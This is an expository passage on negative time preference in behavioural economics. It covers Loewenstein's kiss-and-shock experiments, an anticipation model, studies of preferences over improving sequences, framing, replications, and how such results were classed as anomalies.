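The kiss was worth most at a delay of three days. It was worth 1.30 times its immediate value at three hours and 1.59 times at one day. The shock seemed about equally bad at delays of up to three days, then steadily worse at longer delays. Its weight of 1.23 at one year corresponds to a measured discount rate of −19 percent, and its weight of 1.84 at ten years to a rate of about −6 percent a year.

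Money showed no such reversal. At a delay of one year, the discount rates were 117 percent for gaining 4 dollars, 85 percent for losing 4 dollars and 10 percent for losing 1,000 dollars. The sign effect appeared, but the size of the sum mattered far more. Loewenstein suggests that the students may have treated money conventionally because they could save or borrow it, which is the same as the earlier argument about the drawer.

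Loewenstein chose the kiss partly to rule out two other reasons for delaying a pleasure. The first is scarcity. Raspberries are worth more in winter because they are hard to get, but a film star's kiss is as scarce today as it will be in three days. The second is that a student might want time to prepare, but Loewenstein argued that someone who already has one day to prepare gains little from having three.

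The data are too imprecise to support that answer. The standard error at three days is 0.49, so the difference between 1.59 and 1.78 could easily be chance. About three quarters of the rise happens within the first day, which is when preparation would help most. Even the peak of 1.78 is only 1.6 standard errors above 1, and the shock at one year is just over one standard error above it.

Averages of ratios are also sensitive to single extreme answers. If 29 students would pay the same for a kiss at either date, and one would pay 1 dollar for a kiss now and 20 dollars for one in three days, the average ratio would be 1.63. The kiss therefore illustrates well how a rate could be negative for a gain, but it is weak evidence of how many people have negative rates.

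### The model of anticipation

Loewenstein explains both results by adding the utility of waiting to the ordinary model. Suppose a brief event will bring utility u after a delay T. When the event is a time s away, anticipation adds utility at the rate a · u · e^(−ds). Here a is the strength of anticipation, which is greater for events that people can picture vividly, and d is how fast anticipation fades with distance in time. If d is 1 per year, an event a year away gives 37 percent as much anticipation as one about to happen.

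Anticipation is spread over the wait, so the person discounts it too, at the ordinary positive rate ρ. At time t from today, the event is T − t away. Adding up the discounted anticipation from now until the event gives

a · u · ∫₀ᵀ e^(−d(T−t)) · e^(−ρt) dt = a · u · (e^(−ρT) − e^(−dT)) / (d − ρ)

The event itself is worth u · e^(−ρT) today, so the total value is

V(T) = u · [e^(−ρT) + a · (e^(−ρT) − e^(−dT)) / (d − ρ)]

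Loewenstein uses α, δ and r where this report uses a, d and ρ, and he allows the event to last for some time. The formula here is for an event so short that its length makes no difference. It assumes that d is larger than ρ, because people provide for things, such as retirement, that are too far off to excite or frighten them.

Now suppose that the person puts off an immediate pleasure by a very short time h. Discounting costs them ρ · u · h. But they gain a short spell of anticipation at nearly full strength, worth a · u · h. The value therefore rises at first if a is larger than ρ. It goes on rising until

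T = ln[a · d / (ρ · (a + d − ρ))] / (d − ρ)

With a = 0.5, d = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the best delay is about 1.4. The next table gives the value of the event and of its anticipation at various delays, with u = 1.

| Delay T | Event itself | Anticipation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 1.12 |
| 4.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
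| 10 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

If the unit is a year, an observer unaware of anticipation would measure a rate of about −17 percent over one year and about +6 percent a year over ten, even though the person's pure time preference is positive throughout. Loewenstein calls this preference for earlier utility "discounting". He calls the fall in an outcome's value with delay "devaluing", which is negative at first in this example.

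For a pain, all the values change sign, so the best time for a pleasure is the worst time for a pain. The person would rather have the pain at once than after any delay shorter than 4.35 years, but would prefer a longer delay to having it at once. Loewenstein sees this pattern in how people schedule dental visits. They put off the visit as long as no one presses them, but when a reminder card arrives they ask for the first available appointment. A single constant discount rate, positive or negative, cannot produce both behaviours.

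The utility u multiplies the whole formula, so a stronger shock increases dread and pain in the same proportion and does not change which date is best. This fits the fourth experiment by Mischel and colleagues, in which people tended to choose the earlier shock whether the shocks were strong or weak.

Whether people want to delay an event depends partly on how long it lasts. Anticipation can prolong the enjoyment of a short pleasure, but a long one already provides plenty, and delaying it means discounting all of it. With the numbers above, nobody would delay a pleasure that lasts more than about 6.9 years. Likewise, people should want to get brief pains over with and put off lasting harms, such as Loewenstein's example of losing a leg.

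The model can also connect negative rates with the sign effect, because dread can lower one person's discount rate for losses and turn another's negative. At very short delays, the effective rate is ρ − a, where a is the strength of savouring or dread. Suppose that ρ is 10 percent and that people do not savour money. If their dread of a fine has a strength of 0.08, their rates are 10 percent for gains and 2 percent for fines, a gap within the range that Thaler found. If the strength of dread is 0.12, the rate for fines is −2 percent.

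But this requires dread to be stronger than savouring, because the model would predict no sign effect if *a* were the same for gains and losses. Hardisty (2011), in *Temporal Discounting of Losses*, later concluded that dread is stronger, and that this is why almost everyone wants gains at once but people disagree about when to take losses.

The model can match the 30 students' answers about the shock at one year and at ten with a = 0.28, d = 0.21 and ρ = 0.02, but a model with three adjustable numbers should be able to match two points. It fits their answers about the kiss less well. The kiss's value falls by 26 percent between three days and one year and then by only about 8 percent a year, and no constant ρ can produce both declines. Given the size of the standard errors, these results neither refute nor confirm the model.

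When the best date arrives, a person who follows the model is in the same position as at the start, so they have the same reason to wait again. Loewenstein calls this reverse time inconsistency because the person becomes more patient than they planned, whereas most writers on inconsistency worry about people who become less patient. For example, some children hoard their Hallowe'en candy until it is stale and their parents throw it out, and some adults say they desperately need a vacation but keep saving up their vacation days.

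Loewenstein gives two reasons why most people do not put off a pleasure for ever. Someone who breaks a plan once may not believe their next plan, and it is hard to savour a dinner you do not expect to eat. Many plans also involve a reservation or another person, which makes them awkward to change.

### Hamster cages and a French dinner

The shock and the kiss were hypothetical, and Loewenstein expected critics to object. He pointed out that earlier experiments with real shocks had given similar results. Later laboratory tests with real pain have also found that some people choose to have it early. There was no comparable evidence for the kiss. Loewenstein also conceded that it is difficult to generalise from electric shocks to economic life, so he asked people about an unpleasant job.

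Respondents named the lowest payment they would accept to spend three hours cleaning 100 hamster cages in a psychology department's animal laboratory. They would be paid immediately, regardless of when they did the work. On average, they asked for 30 dollars to clean the cages within the next week and 37 dollars to clean them in a year's time. Only 2 of the 37 respondents asked for less to do the job in a year than to do it that week.

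Under ordinary positive discounting, people should ask for less money when the work is far off. Here the work's weight rises to 1.23, the same as for the shock at one year. Interest on the money cannot explain the difference, because the payment is immediate in both cases. The figure of 2 in 37 is also more persuasive than an average, because no single extreme answer could produce it. However, the other 35 include people who asked for the same amount at both dates.

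A student might charge more for the later job for reasons other than dread. They may expect to earn more in a year, which would make three hours of their time worth more. They may have graduated and moved to another city by then. Or they may want to be paid for the nuisance of committing themselves a year ahead.

Loewenstein's clearest result on delaying a pleasure comes from a choice between two dinner plans. He asked 37 undergraduates whether they would prefer a meal at a fancy French restaurant this weekend or next weekend, with dinner at home on the other dates. He told them to ignore scheduling, and 84 percent chose next weekend. This simple choice avoids the averaging problems that affect his result for the kiss.

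The question was still hypothetical. The students also did not have to accept a worse dinner to have it later, so their preference for waiting may have been slight. The delay was only a week, and in the model, a person who prefers next weekend to this one may not want to wait until next year. The students' choice belongs with the evidence on single gains because it involves only one special meal. Similar questions with two or more good meals also raise the problem of how people arrange a series.

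### Illness now or in ten years

By the 1990s, researchers were asking the same questions about health, where the timing of harm matters in practice. A programme that prevents illness has costs now and benefits years later, so its apparent value depends heavily on the discount rate.

Redelmeier and Heller (1993) asked medical students and doctors to rate how bad it would be to spend four months with a colostomy bag, with painless blindness in both eyes, or with depression. Each condition could begin at one of five times, from immediately to ten years later. Sun and colleagues report that 10 percent showed negative time preference, meaning that the later illness seemed worse.

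If someone rates the badness of blindness as 50 now and 55 in ten years, the weight at ten years is 1.1, and the measured discount rate is about −1 percent a year. Because this method doesn't involve money, people's answers don't depend on whether they could save or borrow. One weakness is that people may rate how bad the illness would be at the time, without considering how much they care today about something so far away. If so, someone who expects to have small children in ten years could rate depression then as worse than depression now, only because more people would depend on them.

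The tasks are too different to compare this ten percent directly with the half of Yates and Watts's participants who brought small payments forward. Four months of illness also lasts much longer than an electric shock, and Loewenstein's model implies that people have less reason to bring a harm forward if it lasts. Another health study from 1993, by MacKeigan and colleagues, is consistent with this. According to Sun and colleagues, it found that people considered a brief loss of health worse the further in the future it was.

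Health economists also began to study these answers for their own sake. In 2000, van der Pol and Cairns published *Negative and Zero Time Preference for Health*. A health care planner who applied a negative rate would accept somewhat more illness now to prevent a smaller amount later.

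## Choices between sequences, 1987 to 2008

Most early experiments asked about a single gain or loss. But people often have to arrange several events, such as a month's chores and treats or a career's pay. When researchers began to ask about such sequences around 1990, answers that implied a negative discount rate became common, for gains as well as losses.

In the discounted utility model with a positive discount rate, people should put the best event first and the worst last. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, point out the odd implication that, with the lifetime total held constant, people should want their standard of living to fall and their health to get worse over their lives. In the experiments, most people chose an improving sequence, a series in which the better outcomes come later.

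### Rising and falling pay

In *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?*, Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991) asked museum visitors to choose between jobs that paid the same total and differed only in the order of the payments. *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 2008) reports that 83 percent preferred a five-year salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000.

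If the steps are equal, both salaries add up to 125,000 dollars, but the falling one is better for anyone who can save. They could put aside 4,000 dollars in the first year and 2,000 in the second, then use the savings to top up their pay in the last two years. They would spend the same amount each year as the rising salary allows and, at 5 percent interest, have about 1,080 dollars left at the end.

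The visitors do not seem to have chosen rising pay mainly because they overlooked this argument, since explaining it to them had little effect. Some may have doubted that they would save the 4,000 dollars. With a rising salary, they would get the money later without having to save it. Loewenstein and Prelec list rising wages alongside retirement plans as arrangements that help people put off spending.

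A falling salary may also look like bad news, because people associate pay with how well they work. The preference for rising payments was particularly strong when the researchers described the money as wages. Respondents may also assume that the trend will continue, so that a salary that has dropped to 23,000 dollars will fall to 22,000 the year after. Frederick and Loewenstein suspect that people imagine this even when the experimenter assures them that it won't happen. Someone who does so is comparing two different totals, so researchers cannot infer their discount rate from their choice.

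When the totals are equal, a choice also doesn't show how much people would give up for improvement. Hsee, Abelson and Salovey (1991) provide some evidence. Frederick and colleagues report that their participants rated a rising series of salaries as highly as a falling series that paid much more in total. But people do not always choose what they rate highly. In a later experiment by Hsee, described by Frederick and Loewenstein, participants chose between four dinners worth 20, 27, 38 and 50 dollars, in that order, and four worth 50, 42, 33 and 20 dollars, which came to 10 dollars more in total. Although 68 percent predicted that the rising series would be the better experience overall, 51 percent chose the falling one.

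### Headaches and other discomforts

Pain avoids some of the problems with salaries because nobody can store it. Chapman (2000) described series of headaches that had the same total amount of pain but either eased or worsened over time. The series lasted from an hour to twenty years. According to Frederick and colleagues, between 82 and 92 percent of respondents preferred the easing pain at every length.

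Here too, people may imagine the series continuing past its stated end. A headache that worsens for a year sounds like a disease, and people may not believe that it will vanish when the year ends. This explanation is less convincing for short discomforts with a clear end. Varey and Kahneman asked about unpleasant experiences lasting between 2 and 20 minutes, and people strongly preferred those in which the discomfort decreased. Loewenstein and Prelec add that people kept this preference even when it meant more discomfort overall.

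Ross and Simonson (1991) found a similar preference for good endings with small sums of money. Most people would rather lose 15 dollars and then win 85 than win 85 and then lose 15. The questions were not about the delay between the two events, and a preference for ending on a win may have little to do with time.

### One dinner or two

To find out whether the series itself matters, researchers have to ask the same people about an event alone and as part of a series. Loewenstein and Prelec did this with the French and Greek dinners from the opening section. Of 95 Harvard undergraduates, 82 preferred the French restaurant. When these 82 considered only the French dinner, 80 percent wanted it in one month rather than two. When they also had to schedule a Greek dinner, with one dinner per month, 57 percent put the French one last.

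No discount function can produce both answers in the same person, because the first requires the weight to fall between the two months and the second requires it to rise. Since 80 percent and 57 percent add up to 137 percent, at least 37 percent of these students must have given both answers.

The 57 percent alone is weak evidence, because an evenly divided group of 82 could easily produce it by chance. The increase from 20 to 57 percent in the share of students who wanted to wait for the French dinner is much stronger evidence. Loewenstein and Prelec saw the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. This result is more surprising, because most people eat at home most nights anyway, so mentioning it adds nothing to what they will get.

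Savouring can explain why someone saves a dinner for last, but it applies equally to a single dinner. Loewenstein and Prelec therefore looked for motives that arise only in a series. People get used to what they have and judge the next thing against it. They mind a drop more than they enjoy a rise of the same size, and an improving sequence gives them a series of rises. People may also give extra weight to the last event because they expect to remember it best.

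### The aunt and the friends

Loewenstein and Prelec then varied the time between two events. They asked 48 visitors to the Museum of Science and Industry in Chicago to imagine having to make two weekend trips to a city where they had once lived. They would spend one weekend with an irritating aunt who cooks horribly, and the other with former colleagues they liked a lot. Each visitor answered for three pairs of dates.

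| First trip | Second trip | Put the aunt first |
|---|---|---|
| This weekend | Next weekend | 43 of 48 (90%) |
| This weekend | In 26 weeks | 25 of 48 (52%) |
| In 26 weeks | In 27 weeks | 40 of 48 (83%) |

Suppose a visitor has a constant negative discount rate, so that the weight of an outcome rises by 1 percent a week. As with the two dinners in the opening section, the advantage of seeing the aunt first is proportional to the difference between the weights at the two dates. For this weekend and the next, the weights are 1 and 1.01, a difference of 0.01. For this weekend and 26 weeks from now, they are 1 and 1.01²⁶, or about 1.295, a difference of 0.295. For 26 and 27 weeks from now, the difference is about 0.013.

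The advantage is therefore almost 30 times as large for the widest gap as for the first pair of dates. A person with this rate would always put the aunt first, and would care most about doing so when the trips are half a year apart. If other considerations or careless answers sometimes affected the choice, they should have mattered least at that gap, yet the fewest people put her first there. The same reasoning applies to any other constant negative rate, because the weight always rises more over 26 weeks than over one.

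Loewenstein and Prelec write that the answers for the widest gap imply a lower weight for 26 weeks from now than for the present. This is true only of some people, since 25 of the 48 visitors still put the aunt first and 23 put her last. But 43 put her first when the trips were a week apart this month, so at least 18 people must have put her first then and last when the trips were half a year apart. In the third question, 40 put her first. The 43, 23 and 40 add up to 106 answers, 10 more than two for each visitor, so at least 10 people must have put the aunt first, last and first again.

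A discount function that rises from each weekend to the next, even at a varying rate, would also rise over the whole half-year, so it cannot fit those ten people. A function that rises this week, falls at some point during the next 25 weeks and rises again in week 27 would fit, but there is no obvious reason for anyone's weights to follow this pattern.

Frederick and Loewenstein doubt that the series matters in this example. People may want to get the visit to the aunt over with, and might give the same answer if it were the only visit. That could well explain the 90 percent, since nobody asked these visitors about the aunt alone, but it does not explain the answers of the ten. In Loewenstein's model of anticipation, a bad event seems worse as it moves further away, up to a certain delay, and then less bad. For someone who would rather see the aunt in 26 weeks than now, 26 weeks is already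 past that delay, so they should prefer week 27 to week 26.

Loewenstein and Prelec call the pattern a "magnet effect", because the two visits affect each other strongly only when they are close together. They explain it by combining a preference for improvement, which depends on the order of the events, with ordinary positive discounting, which depends on the time between them.

For example, suppose that seeing the aunt first adds a bonus equal to 10 percent of the difference in utility between the visits, and that the weight on future utility falls by 0.4 percent a week, a yearly discount rate of about 23 percent. If the visits are a week apart, delaying the friends loses only 0.4 percent of that difference, so the person clearly prefers to see the aunt first. If they are 26 weeks apart, the loss is 9.9 percent, and the person hardly cares which comes first. If they are in weeks 26 and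 27, the loss is again below half a percent. A person with a positive discount rate can therefore give all the answers that seem to show a negative one.

### Measuring improvement and spread

People do not simply arrange events from worst to best. When Loewenstein added a lobster dinner to the third weekend of both 1987 dinner plans, the share of students who chose to have the French dinner on the second weekend fell from 84 to 46 percent.

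The lobster dinner is the same in both plans, so under separability it cannot affect the choice. At least 14 of the 37 students must have changed their preferred date for the French dinner once both plans included the lobster dinner. Loewenstein and Prelec suggest that people also like to spread good things evenly. They derive measures of improvement and spread from the running total of utility.

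The calculation in their 1991 paper gives a fancy dinner a utility of 1 and a dinner at home a utility of 0. It takes four steps:

1. Add up the utility received by the end of each weekend. If the French dinner comes first and the other two dinners are at home (plan A), the running total is 1, 1, 1.
2. Work out what the running total would be if the same utility arrived at an even pace. For plan A this is 1/3, 2/3, 1.
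3. Subtract the actual running total from the even one. For plan A this gives −2/3, −1/3, 0. A negative number means that the person has used up utility faster than the even pace, and a positive number means that they have saved some for later.
4. Add the differences to get the measure of improvement, which is −1 for plan A. Then add them again without their minus signs to get the measure of spread, which is 1. A lower spread number means that the good events are more evenly distributed.

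| Plan | Utility by weekend | Running total | Even pace | Difference | Improvement | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: French, home, home | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | −2/3, −1/3, 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B: home, French, home | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 1/3, −1/3, 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| C: French, home, lobster | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 2/3, 4/3, 2 | −1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| D: home, French, lobster | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 2/3, 4/3, 2 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1 | 1 |

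Plan B beats plan A on both measures. Between C and D the measures conflict, because D improves more but C is more even. In the 1993 version of the model, the value of a plan is

V = total utility + β × improvement + σ × spread

where β is positive for people who like improvement and σ is negative for people who dislike uneven plans. The total utility is the same for A and B, and for C and D, so it drops out:

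V(B) − V(A) = β × (0 − (−1)) + σ × (2/3 − 1) = β − σ/3

V(C) − V(D) = β × (0 − 1) + σ × (2/3 − 1) = −β − σ/3

With a negative σ, the first difference is always positive, but the second is positive only if the dislike of unevenness is more than three times as strong as the liking for improvement. When the lobster dinner counts as 2 instead of 1, as in the 1993 paper, the dislike of unevenness only has to be stronger than the liking for improvement.

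Loewenstein and Prelec estimated both numbers by asking 52 museum visitors to rate 30 plans for five weekends. Each plan arranged one very enjoyable weekend, two moderately enjoyable ones and two boring ones in a different order. Forty visitors liked improvement and 35 disliked uneven plans. The average β was 0.28 and the average σ was −0.13. A person with these values would choose D over C whether the lobster counts as 1 or 2. The model can therefore explain why adding the lobster weakens the preference for waiting, but with these values it does not explain a reversal. The students divided 20 to 17, so there may have been no real majority for C. Loewenstein and Prelec also found in longer surveys that people give a small premium to plans that start well, which would favour C.

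Another possible explanation for the lobster result is that people care about changes from one weekend to the next. To test this, Loewenstein and Prelec added a weekend at home after the first weekend and another after the second, so that fancy dinners never fell on consecutive weekends. Among 51 museum visitors, 88 percent preferred the new version of B to the new version of A, and 51 percent preferred the new version of C to the new version of D. The pattern was almost the same as before, so the French and lobster dinners affect each other even with a gap between them.

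The ratings of the 30 plans also show that a negative discount rate describes these preferences poorly. When Loewenstein and Prelec fitted the discounted utility model to each visitor's answers, the average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.08 if they allowed only zero or positive rates and 0.38 if they also allowed negative rates. Their own model reached 0.52, though part of that last gain is expected because the model has one more parameter to adjust.

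The fitted negative rates are also far too extreme to reflect general attitudes to time. On average, the weight given to an outcome rose by 23 percent from one weekend to the next, which would multiply it by more than 47,000 over a year. The visitors were evidently responding to a weekend's position in a list of five, not to how many days away it was.

Participants gave their highest average rating, 7.3 out of 10, to a plan that alternated moderate and boring weekends and ended with the best one. The steadily improving plan, with two boring weekends, then two moderate ones, then the best, averaged 6.1. The plan that steadily got worse had the lowest average, 3.3.

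A further 57 visitors rated two sets of plans, one with more boring weekends and one with more very enjoyable ones. Loewenstein and Prelec could then test whether changing a single weekend changed the ranking of the plans, which should not happen under separability. In 29 of 36 comparisons, the ranking moved in the direction that their model predicted. For example, replacing a boring middle weekend with a very enjoyable one helped plans that had little else enjoyable around that time. All the events in both studies were pleasant or merely dull, so it is unclear how well the model works for series of losses.

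### Whether the effect is only framing

A sceptic could accept all these answers and still deny that they have anything to do with time preference. On this view, listing events in a row makes people notice the trend, and they choose the plan that improves because improvement sounds better. This would be framing, where describing the same options differently changes what people choose. The dinner at home seems a clear case, since mentioning it reminds the students of what they would eat anyway, and many of them change their minds.

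Loewenstein and Prelec found further evidence for framing in an experiment of their own. They gave 101 museum visitors two imaginary coupons, each worth up to 100 dollars for a fancy dinner for two, and asked when they would use them. One group heard nothing about a time limit, another had to use the coupons within four months, and the third had two years.

| Time limit | First dinner, median | Second dinner, median | Second dinner, mean |
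|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 13.1 weeks |
| Four months | 2 weeks | 12 weeks | 10.4 weeks |
| Two years | 4 weeks | 26 weeks | 31.1 weeks |

People who had to use two dinner coupons within two years chose to wait, on average, more than twice as long as people with no time limit. The limit should have shortened the average wait, because people who would otherwise have waited more than two years had to choose earlier dates, while everyone else had no reason to change theirs. Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that mentioning two years makes people think of the whole period and spread their dinners over it.

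Another explanation is that coupons usually expire. Visitors who were not told of a limit may have assumed one, or worried that the restaurant would close, and a promise of two years would have reassured them. The visitors also did not spread their dinners evenly. If only the measure of spread mattered, the best dates for two equally good dinners in 104 weeks would be weeks 26 and 78, but the median visitor chose weeks 4 and 26. If visitors had a two-year period in mind, ordinary impatience still had a large effect.

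The spacing of the visits to the aunt and friends also fits the framing explanation. Two adjacent weekends look like one plan with a beginning and an end, while a weekend now and another in half a year look like separate occasions. Loewenstein and Prelec likewise hold that people apply negative time preference "selectively", to events they see as parts of a meaningful series.

Loewenstein and Prelec reply to the sceptic that a question about one dinner is framed too, because nobody eats only one dinner in two months. A student who asks for the French dinner in one month is also choosing what to eat on the other date, but the question doesn't mention that date. They reject researchers' earlier assumption that such isolated choices reveal a person's "raw" time preference, from which one could work out their preferences over whole careers or retirement plans. They suggest that some people seem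 more impatient than others because they think of their lives as a string of unrelated choices, rather than because they care less about the future. In *Beyond Time Discounting* (1997), they later put this in terms of whether something has "reminded" a person that the events form a series.

The reply shows that if both questions are frames, nobody can treat the choice of the 80 percent who want the French dinner sooner as the true preference and that of the 57 percent who save it for last as a mistake. But the choice of the 57 percent can't be treated as the true preference either, so the reply does not support the idea that these people have negative pure time preference. Loewenstein and Prelec seem to accept this, since they write that seeing events as a series creates "an appearance of negative time preference".

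### When people build or price a series

In nearly all these experiments, people chose between finished plans or rated them. Frederick and Loewenstein suspected that this method draws attention to the trend, so they tried others, first asking people to build their own series. One hundred people waiting for possible jury duty in Pittsburgh distributed 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. Ninety students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) distributed 20 headaches, 20 massages and 20 sushi dinners over five years. For headaches, an improving series has more of them in the early years.

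| Group | Event | Declining | Flat | Improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential jurors | Films | 19% | 55% | 26% |
| Potential jurors | Massages | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| Potential jurors | Headaches | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| MIT students | Headaches | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| MIT students | Massages | 27% | 61% | 12% |
| MIT students | Sushi dinners | 37% | 55% | 8% |

About half of the series were flat, and declining series were as common overall as improving ones. A majority chose improvement in only one case, the students' headaches. Only about one in ten students saved more massages or sushi dinners for the later years.

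Equal division is an easy rule to follow when dividing 20 items among five boxes, so this method may favour flat series, just as choosing between finished plans favours improving ones. The method also makes it more obvious that a better future requires giving something up, because every massage put in year five must be taken from another year.

Putting off massages was almost uncorrelated with bringing headaches forward (0.03 among the potential jurors and 0.05 among the students), although the two should have gone together if each person had a single discount rate. A general concern for later years therefore does not seem to explain why some people take their headaches early.

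Frederick and Loewenstein then asked 181 Princeton undergraduates to put dollar values on series of payments. They described a laboratory that would pay the students 2,000 dollars now and 1,000 in a year for taking part in a study. A second laboratory would pay 1,000 now, and the students filled in the payment in a year that would make its offer equally good. Anyone who preferred rising payments should have written less than 2,000 dollars, but only 4 of the 181 did. The average answer was 2,711 dollars, which means that 1,000 dollars now was worth 1,711 dollars in a year, a measured discount rate of about 71 percent.

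The contrast was less extreme for the French and Greek dinners. In a group of 340 students and airport travellers, half said which order they preferred and half said which they would pay more for. Of those stating a preference, 51 percent put the French dinner last, compared with 37 percent of those thinking about payment. When 140 other students answered both questions, 131 gave the same answer to both, and about two thirds put the French dinner first. Frederick and Loewenstein think that these students noticed the conflict and settled it by deciding that it makes no sense to pay more for a delay.

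The same difference appeared for unpleasant tasks. One series began with an electric shock and a blood test on Monday, continued with a hand in ice water on Tuesday, and ended with counting words on Wednesday. The other had the same tasks in reverse order. Of 131 students, 73 percent chose to start with the shock. But when other students each named the lowest payment they would accept for one of the series, the amounts were about the same for both. When 150 students priced both series, 65 percent asked for exactly the same amount for each.

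This suggests that people have a slight preference about the order of the tasks, enough to decide between two free options but not enough to make them ask for a different fee. If so, many of the percentages from choices between equal totals exaggerate how much people care about order.

In a final experiment, on a single unpleasant event, Frederick and Loewenstein asked people waiting for a fireworks display in Boston to imagine eating three fluid ounces of ketchup for an immediate payment. When the choice was between today, tomorrow and three months from now, 81 percent chose today. When other people named their lowest price for each date, only 14 percent asked for less to eat it today than on the later dates. Most of those whose prices differed asked for more to eat it today, which is ordinary positive discounting.

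However, people who name a price sometimes still want to get an unpleasant task over with. Respondents who priced cleaning hamster cages wanted more money, on average, for doing it in a year. Loewenstein and Prelec cite a similar result by Carson, Horowitz and Machina (1987), who asked non-smokers to name a price, payable at once, for getting through one pack of cigarettes at various dates. The price rose with the delay, up to ten years. Frederick and Loewenstein's results therefore show that the method of asking can reverse the apparent sign of the discount rate, but not that pricing always makes it positive.

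People who chose to eat the ketchup today averaged 4.8 correct answers on a ten-question reasoning test, compared with 3.4 for those who chose to wait, so the preference for eating it at once does not look like a failure to think.

Some choices of improving series may result from a different kind of mistake. People expect a good experience to seem better after a bad one, but this often does not happen. Frederick and Loewenstein cite an experiment by Novemsky and Ratner (2003) in which people who ate two jellybeans in a row expected such a contrast but did not experience it. A contrast between two dinners a month apart seems even less likely. Someone who saves the French dinner for last because they expect a contrast has wrongly predicted their enjoyment, whatever weight they give to later months.

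### Later replications and streams of money

The basic findings have held up in replications. In an online survey, Castillo, Sun and colleagues (2022, *Save the Best for Last I*) asked college students questions modelled on those about the aunt and friends. As in Chicago, fewer students saved the best for last when the time between the activities was longer.

Castillo and colleagues also varied the number of activities, and fewer students arranged them perfectly from worst to best as the number grew. People may care just as much about improvement in a long series, but a single slip or a wish for variety is much more likely to spoil a perfect order. Three activities have only 6 possible orders, while eight have 40,320. In another study, 192 students arranged events of different kinds, including exercise, schoolwork and leisure. Fewer of them saved the best for last than in earlier research,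 and they did so most often when the series involved food or something noxious.

All these events were hypothetical. *Save the best for last II* compares college students' answers about hypothetical and real events. The students ranked the events much the same way in both cases, but the order they arranged them in varied more. The researchers also tested four preschool children. Two saved the best for last with academic activities, and none did with leisure activities. Four children are too few to show how common either pattern is at that age.

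With streams of money, experimenters can make a preference for improvement costly. In a 1997 experiment reported in *Violations of Present-value Maximization in Income Choice*, Gigliotti and Sopher tested whether people choose the income stream with the highest present value, which is its total after discounting later payments at the interest rate. Two thirds did not. They then changed the experiment in several ways to impose costs on people who failed to maximise present value. Violations fell substantially, but a sizeable minority still violated the rule systematically.

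The fall suggests that many people prefer a rising or flat income only when they give up little to get it, as with the order of the unpleasant tasks. The two thirds is also not the share of people with negative discount rates, because a person who picks a flat stream over a falling one with the same total breaks the rule too, and may only want to avoid the trouble of saving.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the remaining violations. In *Choosing monetary sequences*, Manzini, Mariotti and Mittone (2010) found that discounting alone could not account for almost 30 percent of their data, even when people's discount functions could vary freely. These deviations formed clear patterns, whereas random mistakes would be scattered over all the possible choices. A two-step model fitted much better. In this model, people first compare the discounted values of two streams, then use another criterion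 if that comparison does not decide between them.

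## How negative answers were classed as anomalies, excluded or left unreported

By the late 1980s, several results conflicted with the discounted utility model, and Loewenstein and Thaler (1989) wrote a column on choice over time for the "Anomalies" series in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. They described situations in which people do not seem to discount money at the market interest rate or any other single rate. The measured rate depended on the size and sign of the outcome, the length of the delay, how the choice was presented, and whether people savoured or dreaded the outcome.

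In 1992, Loewenstein and Prelec proposed a model to explain several of these patterns together. Ten years later, the review by Frederick and colleagues listed six anomalies:

- Measured discount rates are lower over long delays than over short ones.
- People discount gains more than losses (the sign effect).
- People discount small sums more than large ones (the magnitude effect).
- People want more for accepting a delay than they would pay to avoid one. In an experiment by Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay 54 dollars on average to have it now, while people who expected it now wanted 126 dollars to wait a year.
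- People often prefer improving sequences to declining ones.
- People spread good events over time more than the model can explain.

Negative discounting has no entry of its own, though the preference for improving sequences covers part of it. People who would rather take a single loss immediately are mentioned only at the end of the account of the sign effect, in a remark citing six studies in which "a substantial proportion" of participants had this preference.

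This way of sorting the results hides a difference in behaviour. People who pay a fine as late as possible and people who pay it at once can both show the sign effect, so a reader told only that people discount losses less than gains would not know that some people prefer to pay at once. The review's definition of time discounting has a similar effect, since it covers any reason for caring less about a future consequence but not reasons for caring more.

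### Anomaly or mistake

An anomaly is a result that the model fails to predict, and the model may be wrong. Frederick and colleagues doubt that any of the six patterns are mistakes. They contrast the patterns with a well-known error about probability. Many people who read a description of a woman called Linda think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Many of them see the error when they think it over. People who violate the discounted utility model do not usually think they have made a mistake, even when someone points out the pattern.

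An experiment by Frederick and Read gives some support to this view. If people thought they should discount all sums at the same rate, their rates for a small and a large sum should be closer when they judge one after the other. Instead, the gap between the rates for 10 dollars and 1,000 dollars was larger than when people judged the two sums separately. The sign effect was also slightly larger when the same people judged both gains and losses. But seeing two sums together may exaggerate the difference between them, so the result does not prove that people consider different rates appropriate.

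Whether a negative rate is a mistake depends on the outcome. Someone who chooses an electric shock today over the same shock next month breaks no rule they would accept on reflection. Negative rates look most like mistakes when the outcome is a gain of money, because people can take the money early and keep it until they want to spend it.

Some economists who study saving treat a negative estimate of ρ as a sign of a faulty model. Frederick and colleagues describe the positive ρ in such work as an identifying restriction, an assumption the analyst needs to estimate the rest of the model.

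Suppose a household earns 3 percent on its savings and its consumption grows by 5.1 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, this implies a ρ of 1.03/1.051 − 1, or about −2 percent. But the household may have spent more because it had a child, or because its salary rose and it had been unable to borrow beforehand. It is sensible to look for such causes, but an analyst who expects a positive rate has less reason to do so when the estimate is positive. If the household's consumption does not grow at all, the same calculation gives a ρ of 3 percent, and few would ask whether consumption would have grown if the children had not left home. Checking only the negative estimates raises the average, even if each check is justified.

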